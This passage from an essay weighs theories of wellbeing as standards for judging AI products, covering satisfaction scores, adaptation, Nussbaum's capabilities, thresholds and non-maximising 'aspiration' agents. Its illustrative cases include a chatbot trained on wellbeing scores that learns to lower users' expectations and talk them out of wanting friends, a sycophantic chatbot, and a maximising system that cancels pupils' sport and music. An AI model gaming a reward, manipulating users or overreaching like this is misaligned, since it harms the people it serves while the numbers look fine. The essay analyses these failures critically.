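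An objective-list theorist can agree about Ann, since a manipulative family doesn't give her love or friendship. Greta is a harder case. Suppose she joins the breakfast group for night workers and everyone is kind to her, but she feels no enthusiasm for it.

Dale Dorsey gives a strict version of Railton's idea, on which something is good for a person only if they have the right sort of valuing attitude towards it. If Greta's present attitudes were the ones that counted, the company could make friendship stop being good for her by making her stop valuing it. A defender could appeal to Railton's words "rational and aware" and ask what she would value if she understood what the chatbot had done. But somebody would then have to decide what counts as rational, which was Nussbaum's complaint about Harsanyi.

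Fanciullo rejects the strict version for other reasons. Infants and cats can be well or badly off, although they don't seem able to value anything. It would also be strange to think that a lifetime of enjoying food, dancing and books without valuing the enjoyment was no better than one spent staring at a wall. He proposes a weaker condition, that having a good must involve some positive feeling, not just motivation. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every radio he sees but finds nothing appealing about doing so, and Fanciullo thinks this does the man no good.

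On Fanciullo's account, friendship can be good for Greta even if she doesn't want it, provided she feels something positive when she has it. This gives the company a reason to consider how people feel when they are with others, as well as whether they ask to be. If Greta went to several breakfasts and felt nothing at any of them, we should doubt that they did her any good. But the chatbot might have dulled her enjoyment of people as well as her desire for them. An objective-list theorist could then count her lost capacity for enjoyment as a harm in itself.

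The philosopher David Sobel and a co-author defend a hybrid theory, in which a person's attitudes matter a great deal but are not a strict requirement for every benefit. On such a view, friendship could be worth less to Greta because it leaves her cold, but still be worth something.

Railton's objection applies less to capabilities, because giving Greta the opportunity to have friends doesn't imply that she would be better off with them. But if she would never enjoy having friends, the opportunity may add little to her wellbeing. Her claim to it would then have to rest on what others owe her, as with Begon's wheelchair user, who is content with her life but is still owed a ramp.

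### Four changes compared

The two standards agree about some changes and disagree about others:

| Change | Natural-shift baseline | Objective goods or capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Good and natural: Greta moves to day shifts and wants friends again | Acceptable | Better off |
| Good and induced: an AI assistant tells Jayamma what men earn, and she wants equal pay | Suspect | Better off, if she can act on it |
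| Bad and natural: night shifts wear away Greta's interest in friends | Acceptable | Worse off |
| Bad and induced: the chatbot wears away Greta's interest in friends | Suspect | Worse off |

Where the two standards disagree, objective goods and capabilities are the more plausible measure of how the person is doing, while the natural-shift baseline is more useful for judging responsibility. A regulator deciding whether to fine the company needs to know whether the chatbot or the night shifts changed Greta, but a nurse can start helping her without knowing that.

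The table leaves out how the change came about. If the assistant had told Jayamma that the men earned ten times her wage when they actually earned only twice as much, she might have ended up with the same desire and opportunities, but most of us would still object to the lie.

### Combining the standards

A company could use the baseline to flag changes and capabilities to judge them. It would then flag both Jayamma's new ambition and the chatbot's effect on Greta, and would approve the first and condemn the second. But it would never examine the version of Greta's case in which night shifts were to blame. It would also miss losses that involve no change in preferences, such as when people stop calling relatives for recipes because they can ask ChatGPT.

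Reversing the order works better. The company would first look for people who had lost important capabilities, then use the baseline, or preferably a randomised trial, to find out whether its product was responsible. This would identify both versions of Greta and distinguish between them. But the company would have to ask many more people about their lives, including people it had not harmed, and somebody would have to choose the list of capabilities.

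Neither order rules out lying to Jayamma for her own good. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add limits on how a system may influence people. They would have it promote wellbeing, which they take to include both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences, subject to five criteria:

- Inner coherence: the system should not create too much conflict between people's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
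- Reflective endorsement: people should not look back and wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: the system should not move people's preferences too far or too fast from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that affect people's preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what people want, the more it should protect their ability to shape their own future.

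Under the epistemic integrity criterion, an assistant could tell Jayamma what the men earn but could not lie by exaggerating it. The criterion covers only factual errors, so it would not settle whether she deserves equal pay.

Inner coherence is a more doubtful protection for people like Jayamma. Her wants, goals and view of herself fitted together fairly well while she accepted her wages. Learning that she had a right to more might bring them into conflict for years, and a system that avoided such conflict would have a reason not to tell her.

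Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because Kanwal and Tran evaluate the outcome by the preferences people have at the end. A chatbot could pass by making Greta content with what it had done to her. Bounded influence is meant to limit this. One of the distances they suggest is the sum of the differences between a person's preferences and the baseline. For the viewer with preferences of (0.2, 0.8) and a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), that is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 a step. Unlike D, it doesn't depend on what she watches. If the designers allowed a total of 5, the system would exceed that limit at the ninth step.

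Kanwal and Tran let designers choose a baseline to suit the setting, so a designer might compare an AI tutor with a human tutor instead of with no tutor. A designer could also compare Jayamma's assistant with a trade union organiser. This avoids penalising all learning, but whoever picks the organiser has already decided that an organiser's influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. They also leave the limits and measurement methods open, and have not tested the criteria on people.

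They do argue that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. Ruan agrees, and lists requirements that include disclosure, reversibility and people's ability to contest what the system does. Reversibility would matter to Greta in particular. If the company found that its chatbot had weakened her interest in friends, it could tell her and offer a version that wouldn't. She could try it for a month before deciding which she preferred.

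## Whether happiness and life-satisfaction scores can serve as the standard

A company that judges its product by what users can do and be has to choose a list of capabilities and then ask people about their lives in some detail. It could avoid both tasks by asking users to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) reports an average answer of 4.96 among 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. The question takes a few seconds to answer, and asking a million people costs little more than asking a thousand. Users also judge their own lives, so the company doesn't have to decide which parts of a life matter more than others.

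Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that providers should offer an optional mode optimised for long-term wellbeing instead of approval of the next answer, rewarding outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards people's goals. But these outcomes appear weeks later, if anyone measures them at all, while users rate answers during the conversation, so training tends to follow the ratings. A weekly wellbeing score looks like a reasonable compromise.

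### Momentary feeling and overall satisfaction

Researchers can measure happiness by asking people several times a day how they feel and averaging the answers, or measure life satisfaction by asking people to judge their lives as a whole. An athlete in the middle of a hard training session may report feeling bad but still rate her life highly. Hedonists have more reason to care about momentary feelings, while desire theorists have more use for life satisfaction, since people presumably judge their lives partly by whether they have what they want.

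The different scores do not reliably move together. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) report in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* that at the ages when people's pleasant feelings declined, their unpleasant feelings also declined and their satisfaction with work and home rose. In an Australian study that followed the same people for eight years, changes in satisfaction with work and with marriage had a correlation of 0.48, so changes in one accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in changes in the other.

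The score a company chooses, and when it collects it, can determine which product looks best. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the neutral one. The two chatbots did not differ on a broader measure of emotional wellbeing, and the neutral one did better on satisfaction with real-world social life.

### How far people adapt

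Hedonic adaptation is the partial or full return of felt happiness to its earlier level after circumstances change. In 1971, the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared life to a treadmill, arguing that people react briefly to good and bad events and then return to neutral. If they were right, happiness scores would be useless for judging lasting benefits and harms, which would soon stop affecting the scores.

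The best-known evidence comes from *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the non-winners and took less pleasure in several ordinary events.

However, a study with 22 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so the winners could have been noticeably happier without the study showing it. Nobody had measured their happiness before they won, either. The accident victims had not fully adapted, even though people often cite the study as proof of adaptation. They were significantly less happy than the comparison group, and Diener and colleagues calculated the gap as about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists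 would call large.

Panel studies, which question the same people year after year, provide better evidence because they include answers from before the event. Diener and colleagues summarise several, mostly from a large German panel:

- **Marriage:** people became more satisfied for a short time, then on average returned to their earlier level.
- **Widowhood:** satisfaction recovered a long way from its lowest point, but this took about eight years and was not quite complete.
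- **Unemployment:** people who lost their jobs were less satisfied for years, apparently even after they found work again.
- **Disability:** two national panels followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Satisfaction fell and showed very little recovery. Among people certified as fully disabled, it was 1.20 standard deviations below its earlier level.

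Averages also hide a lot of variation. After marriage, some people stayed happier for years and others became less happy and remained so, and these changes roughly cancelled out in the average. Over seventeen years, 24% of the German respondents changed significantly from their early level of satisfaction.

Diener and colleagues kept the idea that people adapt but revised the theory in five ways. After an event, people usually return to a positive level of well-being rather than a neutral one. That level differs from person to person, partly because of temperament. Pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction each have their own level. These levels can change. People also differ in how far they adapt to the same event. So a designer can't correct a score for adaptation by adding a fixed amount, because the right amount depends on the event and the person.

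### A score that returns to 7

Suppose Greta rated her life at 7 before she moved, at 5 in her first month of night shifts, and at 7 again after eight months with the chatbot. The two-point fall is 0.73 of the standard deviation among the Ash users, about the same as the gap for Brickman's accident victims. Her rating has recovered, but she can now see friends without losing sleep on only one evening a week, down from five in her old town.

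At least three things could have brought her score back up. She may really have recovered, perhaps because she now enjoys quiet mornings and long phone calls with old friends. She may have lowered her aspirations, so that a life without friends no longer disappoints her. Or she may be as dissatisfied as she was in the first month but use the scale differently, so that 7 now means "good, for someone on nights".

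A simple model with invented numbers separates these explanations:

satisfaction = 5 + (quality of life − expectations)

score = satisfaction + shift in how she uses the scale

| | Quality of life | Expectations | Satisfaction | Scale shift | Score | Free evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 6 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| First month | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Later, if she recovered | 6 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
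| Later, if she expects less | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Later, if she uses the scale differently | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

Which of these are mistakes depends on one's theory of wellbeing. A hedonist would object only to the last row, because Greta actually feels better in the two rows above it. An objective-list theorist would also object if she feels better only because she expects less. Someone assessing capabilities would point out that even if she has recovered, she still has one free evening instead of five.

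The company could check for a change in how Greta uses the scale by asking her to rate the same description of an invented person's life in the first month and again later. If she gave it 4 the first time and 6 the second, her score for her own life has probably drifted too. But she might also rate the invented person more generously because she has come to expect less of life in general, so this check cannot fully separate the last two rows. Diener and colleagues list a similar unanswered question about how to distinguish passive acceptance of bad circumstances from active coping that resolves them.

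Suppose the company trains the chatbot to raise the scores of people in Greta's position, who start at 5. Helping them ask for day shifts works 30% of the time and adds two points when it does, for an average gain of 0.6. Telling them that friendships always fade, and that needing company is immature, lowers the expectations of 80% of them and adds two points to their scores, for an average gain of 1.6. The system will learn to talk people out of wanting friends, because its training counts only the scores and not the four evenings a week that day shifts would restore. It would do so even if day shifts raised everyone who got them from 5 to a perfect 10, since the average gain would still be only 1.5.

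Measuring later does not solve this. Anderson and colleagues cite Diener and colleagues on adaptation as a reason to look beyond short-term boosts. Waiting does help with pleasures that wear off, as people's enjoyment of warm chatbots did over a month. But Greta's score was most informative in her first month, when it was low, and a company that waited eight months to ask her would have found nothing wrong.

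### Advice that people follow without feeling better

The most relevant AI study on lasting wellbeing is a trial by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. A representative sample of 2,302 British adults each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions across these groups, telling it to give more or less cautious, practical and personalised advice. A control group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

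Among people who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who discussed hobbies and often received advice about them. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, mental health and satisfaction into a single wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, this score had changed less favourably in the problem group than in the control group, by 0.09 on the combined scale. By the follow-up the gap was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so there was no sign of a lasting difference.

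This is not clear evidence of adaptation, because the people who discussed problems had no early advantage to lose. The advice may not have improved their lives, or one conversation may have been too little to show up in a general score. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one. People who followed advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was equally true of those who had talked about hobbies. People who are ready to change may also be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

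The important result for a designer is that the conversations influenced what many people did, but this did not show up in their wellbeing scores. Someone who changes jobs on a chatbot's advice has different opportunities afterwards, for better or worse, even if they feel the same three weeks later.

A later trial found small gains. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao et al., 2026), 486 American students were randomly assigned to use Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot, or to join a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on pleasant feelings, and their loneliness had fallen faster. The app had no significant effect on unpleasant feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. Students who knew they had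 been given a wellbeing app may also have expected to feel better.

The trial also shows that an unchanged score can reflect a benefit. Students with the app maintained their scores on mindfulness and on a broad measure of flourishing, while those on the waiting list declined during the term. If the researchers had followed only the app's users, they would have concluded that it made no difference to either measure.

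Averaging several measures into one score can also hide losses in some of them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and averaged six answers, on life satisfaction, pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. The study reports that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing through less contact with people, although it did not assign anyone to use the service. A one-point rise in pleasant feelings and a one-point fall in unpleasant feelings would cancel out one-point losses in support and belonging, a combination that a companion chatbot might plausibly cause.

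Zhao and colleagues found that participants became less lonely without AI assistants, but their general wellbeing did not change significantly. Two weeks after the break ended, people who had taken the long break felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the comparison group, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither difference had been significant when the break ended. A company that asked only about mood, or stopped asking when the break ended, would have missed these changes.

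### The case for believing people

Defenders of the scores can reply that adaptation is much weaker than the treadmill theory implies. Losing a job, a spouse or the use of one's legs lowers satisfaction for years. The widows Sen described near Calcutta rarely complained about their health, but German widows and widowers reported lower life satisfaction for most of a decade. The German results show that we can't assume people who suffer a serious loss will say they are fine. Sen may still be right about Bengal, because the two surveys used different questions in very different societies.

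A critic might answer that panel studies detect losses, and Jayamma never had fair wages to lose, so yearly ratings of her life would have shown no fall. Comparisons between countries partly answer this objection, because many people in poor or repressive countries have never known anything else. Diener and colleagues cite an analysis by The Economist's researchers in which nine objective characteristics, including income, life expectancy and political stability, explained 85% of the variation in wellbeing between nations. But these are national averages, and a country's average could depend on its income even if the women at one brick kiln reported the same satisfaction as the men.

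Scores can also show what a list of capabilities leaves out. Suppose a man has good health, close friends and a secure job, but rates his life 2 out of 10. Someone who checked only the list would think he was doing well. His answer gives them a reason to ask what is wrong, and perhaps to add something to the list.

Ignoring what people say about their own lives also silences them, and Barnes objects that disabled people are treated this way. The panel results on disability do not undermine her position, because they are averages for people who became disabled during the study, and some of the fall in their scores may come from lost work or inaccessible buildings. Diener and colleagues add that disabled people are usually not miserable. Anyone who cites the fall as evidence relies on disabled people's answers, so they can't consistently dismiss those answers when disabled people say their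 lives are going well.

### What the scores are still good for

The scores work best as a warning. A company should investigate when they fall, but it should not assume that every fall is bad or treat a steady score as proof that nobody has lost anything. An assistant that told Jayamma what the men earned would probably make her less satisfied. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot came closer to making people feel as understood as other people did, and that this partly explained their lower satisfaction with their social lives. Their friends may have been as good as before but judged by a higher standard.

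A fall in one person's score isn't good evidence against a product either. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, around 6% to 8% of people in each group, including the group that only talked about hobbies, developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold or got meaningfully worse. The company should therefore compare how often scores fall in randomly assigned groups.

Such a trial should ask about momentary feelings and life satisfaction separately, and report loneliness and belonging without averaging them into a total. It should also record some facts about people's lives, as the Ash study did in a small way by asking how many days people had left home in the past week. The scores should not be the reward in training, because a system can learn to raise them by lowering people's expectations or gaming the survey.

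Used this way, Greta's score of 7 would count as evidence that she doesn't feel badly off. But because her free evenings have dropped from five to one, the company would still have a reason to ask her what she would do with the other four.

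## Choosing capabilities and setting a threshold for each

Greta's loss showed up in her free evenings and not in her satisfaction score, but only because somebody had decided to count free evenings. Anyone who judges an AI system by what people can do and be has to make decisions like this. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) separates the measure, what people should have, from the rule, which determines how much each person should get. In the capabilities approach, the measure is a list of capabilities. A common rule is that everyone should reach a threshold, the level below which a person does not have enough.

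### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, argues that a decent government must secure at least a threshold level of ten capabilities for every citizen:

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: having good health, enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from assault, and having choice in sex and reproduction.
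4. Senses, imagination and thought: using all three with the help of an adequate education, and with freedom of expression and religion.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without fear or anxiety stunting one's emotional development.
6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on how to plan one's life.
7. Affiliation: living with and caring about other people, and having their respect as an equal.
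8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, holding property, and working on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum justifies her list by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. She does not rely on human nature alone, because people are naturally capable of cruelty, and we do not think a child is worse off for never developing it. She does not rely on satisfaction either. A child with Down syndrome might be content without much schooling, but Nussbaum thinks respecting her dignity requires educating her.

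Nussbaum admits that dignity is a vague idea, and expects people to argue for each capability on her list by showing how it relates to the others. For example, she defends play by pointing to women who do a full day's paid work and then all the housework, which leaves them little time for friends, politics or their own health.

Nussbaum also denies that a large amount of one capability can make up for a lack of another. If Greta's chatbot had taught her Spanish, the company could not count this as compensation for losing her friends.

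### Sen's and Robeyns's alternatives

In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) explains why he hasn't joined the search for a fixed list of capabilities. He doesn't see how anyone could choose the items and their weights without knowing what the list is for, and he doesn't want theorists to replace public discussion. He objects to a single list that theorists draw up for all societies and all time, but not to lists in general, and he has proposed several himself.

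Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, had already argued that a theory of justice must say which freedoms matter, because freedoms conflict and some are bad. A factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air. She reports that when Sen faced such questions in a public discussion in 2001, he said that freedom is always good in itself but can be used badly, just as male strength is good although men can use it to beat women. Nussbaum objects that some freedoms, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without penalty, are unjust by definition.

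Nussbaum is right that somebody must rank freedoms, but Sen can agree and leave the ranking to public discussion. She also treats her list as open to revision and lets each nation work out the details. They differ more about a nation that decides, after discussion, that girls don't need schooling. Nussbaum would say the nation is wrong, while Sen would want the discussion to include people outside the country.

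Ingrid Robeyns also rejects a definitive list, partly because she doubts that Nussbaum's has the political legitimacy that policymakers need. She proposes five criteria for people who draw up their own:

- They should state the list explicitly and defend it.
- They should explain and justify how they arrived at it.
- They should describe the items at a level of detail that suits the context.
- They should first write an ideal list, then a practical one that allows for limits on data, money or politics.
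- They should include everything important, without listing the same thing twice under different names.

A company that sells one general assistant in fifty countries could adopt Nussbaum's list as a set of things its product should not damage anywhere. The items are abstract enough to allow for local differences. Nussbaum accepts, for example, that a right to free speech that suits Germany might be too restrictive in the United States. But she expects constitutions, courts and legislatures to settle such details, and the company has none of these. She thinks multinational corporations can share the duties that the list creates, but she denies that justifying the list automatically entitles anyone to impose it. By analogy, the assistant could teach algebra to a girl who asks for it, even if her neighbours think girls don't need it, but the list alone would not entitle the company to press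 lessons on her.

Following Sen would require public discussion in many countries, including some that do not allow it. Robeyns's criteria are easier to meet right away. Under them, if the company left out bodily integrity because a chatbot cannot observe whether people are safe at home, it would have to say so, so readers would not assume that it considered safety unimportant.

A narrow tool such as an AI tutor needs a shorter list of capabilities to promote. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, connect tutoring systems with senses, imagination and thought. But a tutor that fills every evening with exercises also affects play and affiliation, which a company might overlook if it listed only the capabilities its product was meant to promote. The developers could therefore choose a few capabilities to promote and check all ten for harm.

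A list of capabilities does not cover everything that matters, as Sen shows with an example from medicine. Women tend to live longer than men given the same care, so a health service that aimed only to equalize people's chances of a long life could justify treating men's illnesses more thoroughly than women's. Most people would call this unfair, so a designer also needs rules about how a system treats people, whatever capabilities they end up with.

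### How much is enough

In 1987, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that in economic matters, it is morally important that each person has enough, not that everyone has the same amount. Philosophers call this the sufficiency view. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but eight could survive if they got five each.

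Nussbaum applies a similar idea to each capability separately, but asks for an ample level rather than bare survival. Ratti and Graves complain that the threshold is unclear. Nussbaum leaves the exact level to each nation, but advises making it ambitious and achievable. No nation can meet a threshold that is too high, but nations can meet one that is too low without giving people what their dignity requires. Designers should also avoid basing the threshold on what people currently expect. Nussbaum (2014) argues that having capabilities encourages people to hope for more and prevents "pessimistic adaptive preferences", so a threshold based on low expectations could help to keep them low.

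People also need to be able to count on keeping a capability, which the political theorists Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call capability security. After Vasanti left her husband, she lived on a loan from her brothers, who could have demanded the money back or turned her out of the house. A later loan from SEWA, the women's organisation, gave her much the same opportunities, but she could keep them as long as she made the payments. Similarly, a pupil who can do algebra only with an app has an insecure capability if the company can withdraw the app or raise its price.

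### Objections to thresholds

Defenders of sufficiency often claim both that it is important for people to have enough and that, once they do, inequality between them doesn't matter. The philosopher Paula Casal separates these claims and objects to the second. Suppose all the pupils in a town can read well enough, but only rich families can afford a tutor that gets children into university. The second claim implies that nobody has grounds for complaint.

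Nussbaum makes only the first claim. She calls the threshold a necessary condition of justice and takes no general position on inequality above it. She thinks that for some capabilities, having enough requires equality. Giving women half as many votes as men would insult them even if half a vote were useful, and she thinks education may require something close to equality. For housing, a decent home may be enough, even if some people have better ones. This answers Casal, but a designer who adopts the threshold still has to decide what the system should do for people above it.

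Richard Arneson, another critic, argues that any particular threshold is arbitrary and that giving it priority leads to bad decisions. Suppose the threshold on a reading test is 60 and a school has 30 hours of tutoring to give. It could raise ten pupils from 59 to 60, or one pupil from 20 to 50. If the school judges its success by how many pupils reach the threshold, it will help the ten, although each gains only one point.

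One reply is to add up how far people fall short of the threshold instead of counting how many do. Helping the ten then removes 10 points of shortfall, and helping the one removes 30. This fits Nussbaum's advice that governments should bring people closer to a threshold even when they can't yet get them over it. The choice of 60 remains somewhat arbitrary, but the school can check how much depends on it by repeating the calculation with 55 and 65. The decision is the same each time, because helping the one pupil still removes more shortfall at 65, and the ten have no shortfall at 55.

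A harder problem arises when people can't reach every threshold at once. Nussbaum describes poor parents in India who kept their children out of school because they felt they needed the children's wages to survive. She calls such choices tragic because, whichever capability the parents give up, someone suffers a wrong that nobody in a just society would have to bear. Sen thinks the options in a tragic choice can't be ranked, while Nussbaum thinks one may still be clearly better.

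Her reply is to look for a way to prevent the choice from arising again. The Indian state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the wages the children lost, and she reports that this almost eliminated illiteracy there. When a government can't do everything, she suggests starting with capabilities that help people gain others, as access to credit did for Vasanti. This is good advice for a government, but an AI tutor can't change school hours or provide meals. If a pupil has no time to study because she looks after her brothers, the tutor's developers should make sure it refers the problem to someone who can help, rather than just moving her lessons to late at night.

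### Why a threshold may not make a system stop

Thresholds seem to suit AI systems, because a system that only has to get people over a line could stop once it had done so. But this depends on how designers word the goal. Suppose a school authority tells a system to maximise the probability that all 1,000 of its pupils can read well enough by summer, and the system can choose from three plans:

| Plan | Probability that every pupil is above the threshold |
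|---|---|
| Lessons and regular practice | 99.0% |
| The same, plus nightly checks on pupils at home | 99.9% |
| All of the above, plus cancelling sport and music | 99.99% |

The system will choose the third plan, because the threshold limits how well each pupil has to read but not what the system will do to make sure of it. Moving from 99.0% to 99.9% gains 0.9 percentage points, and cancelling sport and music gains another 0.09. The gains get smaller but never reach zero, and the goal includes nothing to weigh against them. Even if every pupil could already read well enough, the system could not be certain of this, so it would have a reason to keep testing them.

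Requiring success for every pupil makes the goal more demanding than it looks. If each of the 1,000 pupils independently has a 99.9% chance of being above the threshold, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are. To make that chance 99%, the system would have to raise each pupil's chance to about 99.999%.

The authority could subtract a penalty for intrusive measures. If the penalty is half a percentage point for nightly checks and another half for cancelling sport and music, the plans score 99.0, 99.4 and 98.99, so the system chooses the second. But the result depends on the penalties, and the system will give no weight to any harm that the authority forgot to penalise.

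### Agents that aim at a stated level

Another solution is to build systems that don't maximise. Jobst Heitzig and others in a project called SatisfIA design agents that try to land within a stated range, which they call an aspiration. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, of whom Heitzig is one, present an algorithm that works roughly as follows:

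1. The designer chooses one or more quantities and says which average totals are acceptable, for example ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each.
2. The agent uses a model of its environment to calculate which totals it can still achieve on average, now and after each possible action.
3. It selects several candidate actions, and can take safety into account when choosing them.
4. It picks one at random, with probabilities that keep the average within the range.
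5. It sees what happens, adjusts the range for the rest of the task, and repeats the process.

*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* describes the simplest version, in which the agent makes the average equal a single number. Suppose it has to give a pupil exactly a 95% chance of passing an exam, and can offer a light revision plan with a 90% chance or an intensive one with a 98% chance. It would choose the intensive plan five times out of eight, since 5/8 × 98 + 3/8 × 90 = 95. The other three times, it would give her the plan that is less likely to work, which makes sense only if the intensive plan has some drawback that the number doesn't measure.

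A range is usually better. Dima and colleagues show that a designer can set a minimum probability below 1 for each desirable event and a maximum probability above 0 for each undesirable event. The school authority could ask for at least a 98.5% chance that every pupil can read well enough, and at most a 1% chance that any pupil loses sport or music. All three plans meet the reading condition, but the third fails the condition on sport and music. The agent could still choose nightly checks, because the authority didn't mention them.

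To choose among acceptable plans, Dima and colleagues suggest further safety criteria, such as staying close to how people usually do the task. They also think choosing at random can itself be a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This is plausible when there are thousands of acceptable actions and few of them are harmful. But if the authority had set only the first condition, an agent that chose at random among the three plans would cancel sport and music a third of the time.

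The algorithm guarantees success only if the goal is achievable and the agent's model is correct. The model must have a finite number of states, rule out returning to a state after leaving it, and include the probability of every outcome. Nobody has such a model of a pupil learning to read. The guarantee also applies only to averages, so if the designer asked for an average reading score of 60, half the pupils could score 40 and the other half 80. This is a good reason to state the goal as each pupil's probability of being above the threshold.

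Companies can't get this guarantee by telling a chatbot to aim for 95%. According to *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*, the project assumes that programmers write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world. This excludes an agent that consists of a single large neural network. The introduction described the work in 2024 as exploratory, without clear conclusions. It also mentions that an agent might get another system to do the maximising, a problem the project had not yet tackled.

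### A specification for a study assistant

Suppose a company makes a study assistant that helps fourteen-year-olds with maths. After consulting pupils, parents and teachers, it chooses three capabilities to promote. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Capability | Threshold | Evidence that a pupil has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing maths unaided (senses, imagination and thought) | She can solve 60% of new problems at the standard for her age | She gets at least 12 out of 20 in a supervised test without the assistant, six weeks after she last used it |
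| Planning her own study (practical reason) | She can plan a week's work, and can do every assignment without the assistant and lose no marks for it | A teacher discusses with her a plan she made herself, and the school shows that each assignment has another route with the same marking |
| Getting help from people (affiliation) | She can get a teacher's help within two school days, and work with classmates every week | The school keeps dated records of requests and replies, and she says in a confidential survey that she would feel able to ask |

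The maths threshold requires the pupil to demonstrate the skill, so it measures a functioning. Nussbaum accepts requiring functionings of children, because they need some compulsory education to have real choices as adults. The threshold for getting help concerns only opportunity, so a pupil who likes working alone can reach it without asking for help. The six-week gap in the maths test checks that the pupil's ability is secure, meaning that she would keep it if she lost the app.

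A test of 20 problems is not very precise. A pupil who can solve exactly 60% of such problems will fail it about 40% of the time by bad luck. One who can solve 80% will fail only about 1% of the time, and one who can solve 40% will pass about 6% of the time. A teacher should therefore recheck scores near 12 before anyone decides whether a pupil meets the threshold.

The company must also tell the assistant when to stop. It could ask for at least 95% of pupils to reach the maths threshold by the end of the year, with no more than 40 minutes of practice a day. Once a pupil had passed, the assistant would set more exercises only if she asked for them. If she was still below the threshold after a term, it would refer her to a teacher instead of adding practice time, because she may have a problem that more exercises would not fix, such as sharing one phone with two brothers.

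The company should report results for each pupil as well as for each threshold. Suppose that in a school of 200, 188 pupils reach the maths threshold, 180 can plan their own study and 190 can get help. If the same pupils tend to fall short on all three, as many as 180 have reached every threshold. If different pupils fall short on each, only 158 have. The three results would average 93% in both cases.

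Finally, the company would check for harm to the capabilities it did not choose to promote, for example by asking whether pupils have given up sport or sleep to keep up with the exercises. It should also compare pupils who pay for the assistant with those who use a free version, because Nussbaum thinks education may require near equality. If both groups are above the maths threshold but the paying pupils are pulling ahead, this would be a success under the specification, and Casal's objection would apply.

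## Writing capabilities into a system's objective

People set the study assistant's thresholds, and teachers check whether pupils have reached them. An AI system that makes its own plans needs something it can calculate, such as a score for each situation its actions could lead to. A score based on what people are able to do is attractive because a system can't raise it just by changing what they want. But such a score is hard to define without losing what makes capabilities worth having.

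### A formal model of assistance

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, start from a person's resources (x), her own characteristics, such as eyesight and skills (c), and the conditions of her society, such as bus routes and customs (s). The last two are conversion factors. A pattern of use, f, turns all three into a list of things she does and is:

b = f(x; s, c)

Each b describes one way she could live. London and Heidari then define four more objects:

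- Q, her freedom: every way of living open to her, given the resources she could get and the ways she could use them.
- Q*, her real freedom: the members of Q that keep her at or above the threshold for every basic capability.
- v, her values: a separate rating of each way of living for each of her considered life goals.
- M, her best available lives: the members of Q that no other member dominates when she rates them by v.

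Suppose Edith is 81, lives alone and has begun to lose track of her shopping. Her two main goals are having friends to dinner and keeping her privacy. The table gives invented ratings from 0 to 3, and the threshold for nutrition is 2.

| Way of living | Dinners with friends | Privacy | Nutrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready meals | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A carer cooks | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Skipping meals | 0 | 3 | 0 |
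| Cooking with an AI meal planner | 3 | 3 | 3 |

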